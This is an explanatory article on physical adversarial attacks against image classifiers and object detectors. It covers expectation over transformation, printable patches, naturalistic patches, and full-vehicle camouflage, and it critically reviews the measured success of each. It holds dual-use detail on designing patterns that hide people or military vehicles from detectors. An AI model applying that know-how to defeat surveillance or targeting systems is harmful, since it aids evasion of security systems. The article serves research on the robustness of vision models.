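# Physical adversarial attacks on optical, infrared and sonar imaging

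## What separates a digital attack from a physical one

An adversarial attack is a small, computed change that causes a neural network to misread an image. Researchers have known since 2013 that such changes exist, and most attacks built since then are digital, meaning that they edit image files. A physical attack instead changes an object, its surroundings, or the light, heat or sound on its way to the sensor, so that the sensor records a misleading image without anyone editing the file. The sensor may be an ordinary camera, a thermal camera or an imaging sonar. A thermal camera forms images from the infrared radiation that objects emit because of their temperature, and an imaging sonar forms them from underwater echoes.

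Most of the networks under attack are classifiers or detectors. A classifier takes an image and returns a confidence score for each label in a fixed list ("stop sign", "speed limit 45"), and the label with the highest score is the answer. A detector also locates objects. It returns rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a label and a score, and the software discards any box whose score falls below a threshold. To fool a classifier, an attacker must make a wrong label score higher than the right one, while an attacker hiding a vehicle from a detector only has to push the scores of the boxes around it below the threshold.

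### The adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by adding a hardly perceptible pattern, which they found by maximising the network's error. Write x for the image, y for its correct label and f for the network. An adversarial example is then an image x + δ for which

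f(x + δ) ≠ y, while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is an array the same size as the image that holds the amount to add to each pixel. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε caps it. Many papers use the maximum norm, L∞, which is the largest change to any one pixel. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 means that no pixel changes by more than 8 steps, about 3% of the range. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead looks for a δ that makes f(x + δ) = y\*, where y\* is a particular wrong label. Against a detector, the corresponding goal is often to make it return no boxes.

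The arrangement of δ matters far more than its size. The attacker finds δ with the same calculus used to train the network, but holds the network's parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that networks misclassify the resulting images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much stronger. δ is usually tailored to one image, but *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single δ can fool a network on most natural images, which an attacker targeting video would want.

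Separately, attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's structure and parameters and can compute δ directly. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either submit inputs and study the outputs, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. Szegedy's group saw transfer at the start of this research, between networks trained on different subsets of the data, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) also describes it between networks of different designs. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) adds a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the structure but not the parameters.

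### The sensing chain

All of this takes the image as given. In the field, something has to produce it first:

image = R(scene, conditions).

R represents everything the sensor does to turn a scene into an image, from the optics to the chip and the processing after it. Its output also depends on conditions such as distance, angle, lighting and weather. A digital attacker acts after R and can change any pixel, so the network receives R(scene, conditions) + δ, where δ is the attacker's change. A physical attacker must alter the scene, or the signal entering R, so that the recorded image fools the network. This attacker can change pixels only indirectly, through R, and has little control over the conditions.

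*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) also places digital attacks after imaging and physical attacks before or during it. Attacks during imaging include those that tamper with the camera. For example, *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a small scratch on a lens or its protective cover that smears a bright lamp into a streak across the picture. The attack is physical because the sensor records the streak, although someone needs access to the camera beforehand.

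Much work falls between digital and physical attacks. Researchers design an object that could be built, such as a printed patch or a reflector, but test it only in a simulation of the sensor. Such a simulated physical attack provides evidence about a model of R. Pasting a patch into stored photographs is still a digital attack, even if the patch would be easy to print.

### A faint pattern over vehicle video

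A study from TNO, the Dutch applied-research organisation, shows how wide the gap between digital and physical attacks can be. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on public video of nine kinds of military and civilian vehicle. The footage was taken from 1,000 to 4,500 metres away, in visible light by day and in mid-wave infrared by day and by night. They then used a white-box attack to compute universal patterns, limited to 8/255 of the intensity range, and laid these over the video frames to stop the detector from finding any vehicles.

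A pattern computed on two vehicle types and tested on the other seven cut the daytime infrared detector's mean average precision (mAP, a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1) from 0.62 to 0.02, an average reduction of 97%. The average reduction was 87% for infrared at night and 75% for visible light. A pattern computed at 1,500 metres and applied at the other distances cut the daytime infrared score by 89%. The abstract reports a median reduction above 95% both across distances and across vehicle types, but the detailed figures support that only for vehicle types in daytime infrared. The median across distances is about 90%, and the one for visible light is about 78%. Some of the largest reductions mean little, because the detector scored only 0.10 at 4,500 metres without an attack.

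The controls are convincing because random noise of the same strength lowered the score by less than 1%, and a shuffled version of the attack pattern lowered it by 16%.

But all of this happened on stored video. Van Lier and colleagues state that an attacker would need the full model to compute the pattern, and then access to the camera hardware or its output stream to apply it. They suggest an insider, a compromised supplier or a maintenance visit as possible routes. This makes it a cyber-attack with an adversarial pattern as its payload. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) points out that digital attacks in general assume the attacker can modify the model's input, which is hard to achieve in the real world.

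There is no obvious way to reproduce this attack by painting the pattern on a vehicle. The pattern covers the whole frame, but a vehicle several kilometres away fills only a small part of it, and the attacker doesn't control the ground and background that fill the rest. The pattern also stays fixed to the pixel grid while the vehicles in the videos drive in circles, whereas a painted copy would move and turn with the vehicle and shrink with distance. Van Lier and colleagues also note that their pattern adds fine detail which camera optics could keep out of a normal recording, so a real camera might blur away the detail that makes the attack work.

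In the infrared case, the researchers copied each grey frame into the detector's three colour channels but gave the pattern three separate channels. A single-band infrared camera records only one value per pixel, so it could not capture any differences between the pattern's channels.

The closest physical equivalent to the TNO pattern is probably something stuck to the lens, as in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), where a translucent dotted sticker alters every picture the camera takes. But an object on the lens is far out of focus, so it produces soft blobs rather than the TNO pattern's pixel-sized detail. The attacker also has to reach the camera again. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), the noise that early attacks spread across an image "had no conceptual counterpart to the real world".

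### Four requirements for a physical attack

A physical attacker has to change a property of the scene or signal that the sensor responds to. The change must be large enough for the sensor to record, persist as viewing conditions vary, and affect the model that is actually in use. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks that used stickers on real stop signs, and it lists similar obstacles: changing conditions, no control over the background, limits on how faint a change can be, and printing errors. The list doesn't include the model in use, which turned out to matter for the paper's own result.

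The property an attacker can change depends on the sensor. Chen and Chu (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, write the same chain as I = R(X) and sort attacks by the type of R. The attacker alters visible appearance against optical sensors, and the thermal signature or infrared radiation against infrared sensors. Against synthetic aperture radar (SAR), the attacker alters the way a target scatters radio waves or its texture in the radar image. Chen and Chu label half of the 24 attacks in their overview physical, but only one of the six on radar. The labels need some care, because one "physical" attack, by their own description, blends pairs of image samples, which is an operation on files.

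The review does not cover sonar, and the abbreviations SAR and SAS are easy to confuse. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends radio waves from aircraft or satellites, while synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) sends sound through water. They share a name because both combine echoes from successive positions of a moving platform into one sharp image. The waves, the materials that reflect them and the attacker's access to the target all differ, so a result on radar is at most a hint about sonar.

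A physical attack has to reach the classifier through a sensor. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to the classifier they had attacked. They measured the "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that no longer fooled the classifier after being printed and photographed. For a crude one-step method that could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of its range, the rate was 12.5%. It was 61% for the same method at 2/255 and 90% for a subtler iterative method at 4/255. They attribute the higher rates to refined attacks' dependence on exact pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb.

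Faint perturbations can still work in the physical world, however. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary attack at 8/255 weakened when printed, as is usual. The classifier got none of the six attacked pictures right as files, but three right after printing. When they included the real printer and camera in the optimisation, a limit of 4/255 was enough to bring the printed score down to zero, from five of six without an attack. This is a counterexample to the idea that physical attacks must be conspicuous, but a small one. The six pictures were flat prints, which software cropped and straightened before classification, so the attacker had designed everything the classifier received, which nobody could do with a lorry on a hillside.

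A physical attack has to keep working as the view changes, because a camera on a moving car records a sign at a different size and angle in every frame. Attackers usually handle this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a change for its average effect over many sampled viewing conditions. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that hiding a person in one frame may achieve little if the tracking software recovers the identity later, and that success against a visible-light camera may be weak evidence of success against a system that also has a thermal one.

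An attack's success also depends on the model it faces. The stop-sign stickers fooled classifiers that Eykholt's group had built itself. *Adversarial camera stickers* recounts that other researchers then tested the attack on detectors and found that the best ones of the day were not fooled. Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside their paper's scope, and later extended the method to the YOLO detector. In the TNO tests, the daytime infrared pattern cut mAP by 97% on its own footage, but by only 39% on night-time infrared and 29% on visible light. The visible-light pattern cut mAP by 7% and 2% on the two infrared sets. Each set had its own trained detector, so these differences combine the effects of changing the sensor and changing the model, but a real attacker could easily face both changes at once.

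### How researchers measure success

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), but papers define it differently. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines it for classifiers as the percentage of adversarial examples that cause a misclassification. The 2022 survey by Wei, Tang and colleagues counts only objects that the model recognised correctly before the attack. *Attack Anything* (2024) uses the relative drop in a detection score. *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) uses the share of attacked images that show at least one of several predefined effects, including lost detections and detections of nonexistent objects.

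An attack's reported success rate can vary widely depending on which missed detections are counted. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 vehicles normally and only 30 of those 60 under attack. The success rate is 70% if every missed vehicle counts, but 50% if the calculation includes only the 60 vehicles detected without the attack.

Average precision (AP) measures the detector's performance rather than the attack's. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the object's true box enough. The TNO study required an overlap of 50%, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold generally raises recall but lowers precision, and AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average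 precision (mAP) is usually AP averaged over object classes, though *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) averages over several overlap thresholds and warns that definitions differ.

A fall in mAP can also overstate the harm. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) argues that stray false boxes lower the score even when the detector still finds the object that matters. In the TNO results, with the pattern limited to 4/255, mAP fell by a third, from 0.59 to 0.39, but the detector found about as many vehicles as before. Recall went from 0.70 to 0.72 and precision from 0.72 to 0.85.

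## Optimising a change so that it survives the sensor

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to photograph adversarial images and classify the photographs, and they did nothing to prepare the images for the camera. To learn why some attacks failed after printing and photographing, they also distorted the image files in one way at a time. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the successful attacks made with their two simpler methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression did far more damage and could undo 80 to 90% of the attacks made with iterative methods.

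High confidence on the stored image did not guarantee survival either. With one iterative method, photographing destroyed 40% of the successful attacks on randomly chosen images, but 60% of attacks selected for fooling the classifier with at least 80% confidence. The researchers again suspected that these attacks depended on exact pixel values.

Kurakin's group expected attacks to work better if the attacker modelled the camera while computing the change. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) did this by introducing expectation over transformation (EOT). EOT averages over sampled conditions, so the design is optimised for distortions like those it will meet.

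### From a design to a measured result

The best-known object made with EOT is a 3D-printed turtle that a standard image classifier labels "rifle". To make such an object, an attacker first chooses which physical parameters to vary and within what limits. For the turtle, the surface colours could vary but the shape was fixed. The attacker then needs a model of the sensor that uses these parameters to compute the image the camera would record. Athalye and colleagues adapted an ordinary 3D renderer as theirs.

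The program next draws a random set of viewing conditions. For the turtle, these included distance, rotation, background, lighting, camera noise and errors in the printed colours. The program renders the design under each condition, passes the images to the network and computes a loss, a number that falls as the network's output approaches what the attacker wants. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss, then repeats the process with new conditions, often for thousands of rounds. The attacker builds the object only after this optimisation, then measures the attack again with a real sensor.

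Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle and a baseball with adversarial designs and took 100 photographs of each while moving around them. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle, as intended, in 82% of the photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16% and recognised it in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso, as intended, in 59% and recognised it in 10%. It always recognised unaltered prints of both objects. In simulation, 200 designs on ten object models received the intended label in 83% of views on average, with wide variation between designs. The turtle's result was close to that average, but two objects are too few to show how much printing usually reduces an attack's success rate.

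The final measurement also needs a control, because any object stuck to a vehicle may confuse a network. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested patches on vehicle roofs in rendered aerial images. One optimised patch made RetinaNet, a detector used to design the patches, miss 5.3% of the vehicles it had found before. A decal of the same size with no optimised pattern made it miss 3.4%, so most of the apparent attack success came from having a decal on the roof at all.

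### The EOT objective and its penalties

To make a classifier return a particular wrong label y\*, Athalye and colleagues look for the altered design x′ that maximises

E[ log P(y\* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T.

The original design, such as the turtle's normal colouring, is x. Each t is one way of turning a design into an image, for example "seen from above in dim light", and T is the distribution from which the program draws each t. In the notation of the sensing chain, t is a model of R for one set of conditions. P(y\* | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label, and E is the average over T, which the program estimates from a sample. The function d measures how different the altered and original objects would look in the image, on a colour scale close to human perception. The weight λ sets how strongly the optimisation avoids visible changes.

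A wider T generally requires a more visible change, and there may be no solution. For example, no design could survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

Adversarial patches usually have no such limit on visibility. The attacker may change a small area freely, but has to print it. To hide an object from a detector f, a typical attack chooses the patch p that minimises

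E[ L(f(t(p))) ] + α · N(p) + β · V(p), with t drawn from T.

L is large when the detector still finds the object. N(p) penalises colours the printer cannot produce, and V(p) penalises abrupt variation between neighbouring pixels, with weights α and β respectively. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) uses both kinds of penalty.

N is the non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues introduced in 2016 for printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. In its common form, it takes the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour on a list of printable ones and averages over the patch. V is the total variation:

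V(p) = Σ √[ (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² ],

where p(i,j) is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. A uniform area adds nothing to the sum. In a checkerboard of zeros and ones, each pixel away from the edge adds √2. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, explain that cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately, so an attack that depends on them may fail.

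Both penalties only roughly approximate physical limits. Shrestha and colleagues limited detail more directly by blurring the pattern before each evaluation. At the altitude they assumed, one camera pixel covers 5.6 cm of the vehicle, about the width of seven pixels in their two-metre, 256-pixel-wide pattern, so the camera averages out such fine texture. In one of their simulated comparisons, a 1.2-metre patch with no constraints succeeded 4.2% of the time. Adding realism constraints (coarse detail, smoothness, a limited palette and resemblance to a given design) reduced this to 0.1%.

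The right penalties also depend on the medium used to display the patch. In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova and Shumitskaya (2026) used a smartphone screen instead of paper to show their patches to a real face-recognition camera, and reported that they no longer needed the total-variation penalty.

Athalye and colleagues included random colour errors in T instead of using a printability penalty, which steers the design away from colours the printer cannot make. The random errors force the design to work even when the colours come out wrong. This approach suits a printer whose errors vary from one print to the next, as theirs did.

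### An example with two views

A change optimised for its average effect across conditions can still fail in some of them. Suppose an attacker wants to lower a detector's score for a vehicle and can set two parameters, a and b, anywhere between −1 and 1. In view A the score changes by 3a + b, and in view B by −4a + 2b.

| What the attacker optimises | a | b | Change in view A | Change in view B |
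|---|---|---|---|---|
| View A alone | −1 | −1 | −4 | +2 |
| Average of both views | +1 | −1 | +2 | −6 |
| Worse of the two views | −0.14 | −1 | −1.43 | −1.43 |

Optimising for view A alone makes the vehicle easier to detect in view B than it was without an attack. Adding view B to the sample and minimising the average lowers the average change from −1 to −2, but the score in view A now rises by 2, which is outweighed by a fall of 6 in view B. To lower the score in both views, the attacker has to minimise the larger of the two changes. This means setting b to −1 and choosing a so that the changes are equal, which happens at a = −1/7.

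Whether the compromise is worthwhile depends on how far the vehicle's normal score is above the detector's threshold. If the margin is 1 point in both views, the compromise hides the vehicle in both, while each of the other designs hides it in one. If the margin is 3 points, the compromise hides it in neither, and the attacker would do better with a design that hides it in one view.

The mix of sampled conditions matters just as much. With equal numbers of A and B views, averaging favours B. If A makes up 60% of the sample, the best average design becomes a = −1, b = −1, the same as the design for view A alone. The change occurs when A's share passes 4/7, or about 57%. An attacker who misjudges how often the camera will see each view can therefore choose a design that fails in the more common one.

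The example exaggerates the problem because its scores can fall without limit. In Athalye's objective, log P cannot rise above zero, so improving a view that already fools the classifier gains almost nothing, and the optimisation mainly improves the other views. Shrestha and colleagues get a similar effect with a loss that excludes pixels whose vehicle score is below a threshold. If the vehicle in the example scores 1 point above the detector's threshold and the loss counts only the part of the score above that threshold, minimising the average also leads to a design that works in both views.

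Real patches lose strength when they have to work from many views. Shrestha and colleagues attacked a segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a kind of object. They optimised a separate patch for each of 24 rendered frames and compared these with a single patch for all vehicles and positions. With free choice of colours, the individual patches made the model miss all 24 vehicles and removed 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the area they covered. The shared patch made it miss 58% of the vehicles and removed only 6.5% of those outside pixels. The individual patches are a best case, because the researchers scored each on the frame used to design it. They would be of little use on a vehicle seen from more than one position.

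### Three ways to find the design

An attacker who follows gradients needs two sets of derivatives. The first describes how the loss changes with each pixel of the recorded image, and comes from white-box access to the network or a substitute. The second describes how each pixel changes with each physical parameter, and must come from the sensor model. Multiplying them gives the direction in which to adjust the design.

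A differentiable sensor model gives the second set of derivatives exactly. For a fixed pose and fixed lighting, Athalye and colleagues could write the rendered image as Mx plus a constant, where x is the surface texture and each entry of the matrix M is the derivative of one image pixel with respect to one texture pixel. The program recomputes these entries for every new pose. A differentiable model is the practical choice for designs with very many parameters, because a single backward calculation gives the derivatives for all of them. A colour patch of 256 by 256 pixels, for example, has 196,608 parameters.

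Many realistic simulators provide images but no derivatives. An attacker can estimate the derivatives by changing each parameter slightly in turn, rerunning the simulator and measuring how the loss changes. With n parameters, this takes n + 1 runs for each set of conditions, so it suits designs described by tens of numbers rather than hundreds of thousands. Researchers have estimated derivatives this way with RaySAR, a radar image simulator.

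Xu and colleagues computed the loss from photographs of real prints, but calculated the derivatives as if printing and photographing had left the picture unchanged. This approximation is reasonable for a flat picture that software crops and straightens, because each printed point ends up near its original pixel. The approximation would make little sense for an object whose shape changes. The researchers had to take 113 photographs by hand, and the finished examples performed poorly as image files because they had been optimised for the printed version.

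Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, also use no sensor model. They project a pattern onto the object, photograph it, update the pattern and repeat. This removes the difference between designing and deploying the attack, but the target must stay still and have a suitable surface, and the projector and camera must remain in view of it throughout.

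When a design has only a few parameters, the attacker can try different values instead of using gradients. This is often the only option if the attacker can see only the network's outputs, and it also works where a small adjustment changes the image abruptly. Wei and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition that searches for the best position and rotation of an ordinary cartoon sticker by querying the system. HOTCOLD Block, an attack on thermal person detectors, uses particle swarm search, in which a group of trial designs moves towards the best ones found so far. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as parameters are added. With twenty values for each parameter, three parameters give 8,000 combinations and six give 64 million. Evolutionary and swarm methods test far fewer, at the risk of missing the best design.

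### What gets lost between simulation and reality

Biton and colleagues measured how much of an attack's effect can be lost after the design stage. They computed patches for five objects, including a car, a stop sign and a cup, and tested them on two detectors. The average confidence for the correct object was 0.97 without a patch. It fell to 0.66 when the researchers inserted the patches into image files, but only to 0.90 when they printed the patches and photographed them from half a metre away. About three quarters of the effect was lost, even though they used a professional printer that cost about $35,000. One detector was more confident about a potted plant with its printed patch than without it.

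This comparison can't show which step caused the loss. At least four things may go wrong: the printer may not reproduce the design, the sensor model may be inaccurate, the real viewing conditions may differ from those sampled, and the camera may process the image in unexpected ways.

The study by Shrestha and colleagues isolates fabrication error better than most. They printed a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours, scanned it and compared the results with the colours they had requested. The median difference was 14.4 on ΔE00, a scale on which a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and for one colour in twenty it was about 25 or more. The printed colours were 46% less saturated on average. These figures include any scanner error but none from the detector's camera.

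They then optimised one patch using only the measured colours and an otherwise identical patch using the ideal ones, repeating each optimisation three times. The printable patch was clearly stronger against three of six ordinary segmentation models. Against one of these, its average success rate was 78%, compared with 66% for the ideal-colour patch. But it was about 12 percentage points weaker against a model that finds objects from text descriptions, and slightly weaker against two of the four detectors. So a smaller range of colours doesn't always weaken the attack. The particular colours seem to matter more than their number or saturation, though the researchers could not explain why.

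All of those success rates come from rendered images. When Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them, none of the attacks worked. But the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had predicted. It only puts the true rate below 13.3%, which corresponds to 21 trials at the usual 95% confidence level.

Even a perfectly printed patch can fail if the sensor model is wrong, for example because it treats the camera as noiseless. Biton and colleagues photographed an unchanged laboratory scene every 30 seconds and found that 78% of pixels differed between consecutive pictures. That figure makes the noise seem worse than it is, because it includes changes of a single brightness step, but the largest change in each pair averaged 75 steps out of 255.

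Some attackers train a network to predict how printing and photographing will change an image. *TRAP* (2026) describes a small network, trained on a colour chart and photographs of its printed copy, that predicts how a patch's colours will look to the camera. Wang and colleagues report that Jan and colleagues had earlier trained an image-translation network on digital pictures paired with photographs of their prints. Combined with EOT, it outperformed EOT alone in physical tests. Such networks correct for printing, lighting and camera errors together, so an attack can improve without the attacker learning which error had weakened it.

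EOT gives no guarantee under viewing conditions outside T, but making T cover everything is not a solution either. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021) optimised patches over different ranges of rotation and size. They found that wide ranges of rotation produced a "jack-of-all-trades, master of none", and that the size of the patch in the image was a main factor in its success. They do not specify whether they printed the patches for this comparison. Eykholt's group took some of its variation from photographs of real signs instead of simulating it all, which makes the sample more realistic. Athalye and colleagues object that this takes many photographs for each attack and does not extend easily to three-dimensional objects.

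The camera processes the chip's signal before the network receives it. *ISPCloak* (2026) describes this processing as a long sequence of nonlinear operations that turns the noisy raw signal into a colour picture. Their effect can depend on the whole scene. For instance, when a bright patch comes into view, automatic exposure may darken the entire picture, including the patch. Some attackers now include a differentiable simulation of this processing in the optimisation, while others design patterns that a particular camera's processing will amplify.

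An attack tuned to one camera may weaken on another. When Biton and colleagues photographed the same three stickers with different cameras, the iPhone 16 images differed from the digital designs by about a quarter less overall than the stereo camera images did. Lenses, chips and processing all contribute to that gap, so an attacker who has tested a patch on only one camera knows little about how another will record it.

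## Patches, paint and projected light against visible-light cameras

Most physical attacks on ordinary cameras use a printed pattern, because printing is cheap and a print can go on almost anything. Some researchers instead use light that people can't see, or sound that shakes the camera. A printed pattern goes through the most stages before it reaches the neural network, and the printer, the weather, the lens and the camera's software all alter it.

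### From the file to the detector

Printing shifts some of the colours, and the material adds reflections. Where glossy film reflects the sun towards the camera, the camera records a white highlight instead of the pattern. Matte film scatters the reflection, which removes the highlight but slightly lightens the dark areas and lowers the contrast.

The recorded colour of each point on a patch depends on both the ink and the light that reaches it. A uniformly brighter or darker scene does the patch little harm, since the camera adjusts its exposure. A shadow across half the patch does more harm because it adds a strong edge that the attacker didn't design. Coloured light can remove colour differences altogether. Under a street lamp that emits almost only yellow light, a red and a green can both come out as the same dull yellow.

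A flat patch turned by an angle θ looks narrower by a factor of cos θ, so at 60° it looks half as wide. EOT works well here because a few numbers describe every view of a flat sheet. Cloth is harder because a shirt folds differently with each step, and each fold hides part of the pattern, tilts another part and casts a small shadow. The attacker can sample plausible folds during optimisation, but none will exactly match the folds in a given frame.

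Inside the camera, lens blur mixes neighbouring details. If the exposure is too long for a bright patch, the camera records its lightest colours as the same white. JPEG and most video formats then divide the picture into small blocks and store the fine detail within each block only coarsely. Finally, detection software often shrinks the picture before passing it to the network.

### How many pixels a patch covers

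Distance limits a patch more strictly than any of this. If a camera faces a patch of width w at distance Z, the patch spans

p = f · w / Z

pixels in the image, where f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. A focal length of 1,000 pixels gives a picture 1,920 pixels wide a horizontal view of almost 90°. For such a camera and a patch 0.4 metres wide, the formula gives these values:

| Distance | Width of patch in the picture | Patch surface covered by one pixel | Width after shrinking the picture threefold |
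|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 80 pixels | 5 mm | 27 pixels |
| 10 m | 40 pixels | 10 mm | 13 pixels |
| 20 m | 20 pixels | 20 mm | 7 pixels |
| 40 m | 10 pixels | 40 mm | 3 pixels |

The last column applies to software that reduces the picture from 1,920 to 640 pixels across, a common input size for YOLO detectors.

Each pixel averages the colours of the area it covers. If the patch has black and white stripes one centimetre wide, each stripe is two pixels wide at 5 metres and the camera records it clearly. At 20 metres, one pixel covers both a black stripe and a white one, so the camera records grey. Moving from 5 to 20 metres also reduces the patch from 6,400 pixels to 400.

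A patch covers the same share of its wearer at any distance, but it loses detail as the wearer moves away. At 20 metres, a person 1.7 metres tall is 85 pixels high, which may well be enough for a detector to recognise the outline, while the patch is only 20 pixels wide and has to prevent that recognition. Moving closer restores detail but worsens motion blur. Someone walking across the view at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 millimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which smears the pattern over three pixels at 5 metres and less than one at 20.

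Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of patch size in *TPatch* by inserting patches into stored images. Very small patches almost never worked. Against a classifier, success rose smoothly and came close to 100% when the patch was 64 pixels wide. Against the YOLOv5 detector, success jumped at 32 pixels and again at 64. They relate these jumps to the three scales at which YOLOv5 looks for objects. The 0.4-metre patch in the table would appear 64 pixels wide at about 6 metres and 32 pixels wide at about 12. These pixel thresholds come from particular patches and models, so other attacks will have different limits.

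An attacker can enlarge the patch or use coarser shapes, though coarser shapes leave fewer patterns to choose from. The patch's range depends just as much on the camera. A camera with four times the focal length of the one in the table records the same detail at 20 metres as that one does at 5, so a range in metres means little unless the researchers also give the focal length.

### From conspicuous patches to naturalistic ones

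Drenkow and colleagues credit Brown and colleagues (2017) with the first successful patch attack. Brown's group used EOT with many rotations, positions and sizes, so that an attacker could put the patch almost anywhere in a scene and make a classifier return a chosen label. In the same year, Eykholt's group made road-sign stickers that were designed for one object and had to work from the angles at which a driver would see it. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch to hide the person carrying it from a detector.

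The person patch began as random noise, and the optimisation could use any colours that lowered the detector's score. The resulting patches have harsh, high-contrast textures that people notice at once. Naturalistic patches are meant to be less noticeable by looking like ordinary pictures.

Yan, Zou and colleagues, who presented the *Diff-NAT* method at the AAAI conference in 2026, describe three earlier ways to make naturalistic patches. Some attackers impose a fixed style, such as a cartoon. Others start from a chosen photograph and keep the patch close to it. A third group uses an image generator and searches among the pictures it can produce of one subject, such as dogs. All three approaches limit the search to a small set of pictures, which Yan and colleagues argue is why naturalistic patches have tended to be weaker.

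Diff-NAT widens the search by letting the picture's subject change too. It uses Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture matching a text description. The description starts as "A high quality image of a dog", with the word "dog" represented as a list of numbers. Diff-NAT adjusts these numbers to strengthen the attack, so the subject can change from a dog to something else. It alternates between adjusting these numbers and adjusting the noise, which changes the details within a subject. It keeps the noise values within a narrow range so that the picture still looks natural.

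To score a patch, the program pastes it onto the people in a set of photographs and minimises

L = average over photographs of max [ O(j) · P(j) ],

where j runs over the boxes that the detector proposes. O(j) is the detector's confidence that box j contains any object, and P(j) is its confidence that the object is a person. Taking the maximum makes sense because a single confident box is enough to reveal someone.

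On stored images, Diff-NAT cut the average precision of the YOLOv2 detector to 4.37 out of 100, compared with 9.70 for the strongest earlier naturalistic method. Diff-NAT's search for patches is clearly better, but the detector had almost stopped working at either score. Printing and photographing a patch can weaken it by far more than the difference between these methods. Biton's group found that their patches lost about three quarters of their effect this way.

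Yan and colleagues also asked 45 people to pick the four most natural-looking patches from randomised sets, and 34 of them picked the team's best patch. This ranked the patches against one another but didn't test whether passers-by would notice a large, slightly odd picture on someone's chest. Drenkow's team tried semi-transparent patches, which leave part of the underlying surface visible, but had to trade effectiveness against what they call obtrusiveness.

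### Camouflage over a whole vehicle

A patch on a car door doesn't work against a camera on the other side of the car, so full-surface camouflage covers the bodywork with a pattern that is partly visible from every direction. The designer takes a 3D model of the vehicle, unfolds its surface into a flat image and optimises the colours of that image while a renderer shows the vehicle from many viewpoints. Researchers have published a series of such methods since 2018, but they tested them mostly in simulation or on model cars because wrapping a real car is expensive and impractical to repeat for every new design.

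*Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, by Di, Cai and colleagues, describes a test on a real vehicle wrapped in adversarial camouflage. The paper is a preprint posted in March 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. To their knowledge, this is the first attempt to measure full-surface adversarial camouflage on a real vehicle.

Di and colleagues adapted an existing pattern to fit a Peugeot 307 saloon. Cai's group had optimised it against the YOLOv3 detector for a different vehicle shape and tested it on 1:24 scale models. Di and colleagues matched the bonnet, doors, roof and boot of the two shapes, scaled the pattern separately for each part and blended the seams. They then used a neural network to enlarge the design to full size, checked that a printer could produce its colours, and had it made as matte film. They left the windows, wheels and headlights uncovered.

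They photographed the car outdoors with its front facing north, south, east and west in turn, walking around it at two distances and also shooting from about two storeys up. The comparison was the same car without the film, photographed about a week earlier. The two sets together contain 394 images. Six detectors, all trained on a large public collection of everyday photographs and not adapted to the test, produced these results:

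| Detector | Cars missed, no film | Cars missed, with film | AP, no film | AP, with film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.9% | 17.0% | 98.8 | 94.1 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.7% | 10.5% | 98.7 | 95.9 |
| YOLO11 | 4.4% | 7.4% | 99.0 | 97.2 |
| RT-DETR | 0.0% | 2.5% | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| SSD | 14.1% | 12.7% | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6% | 10.4% | 97.4 | 92.0 |

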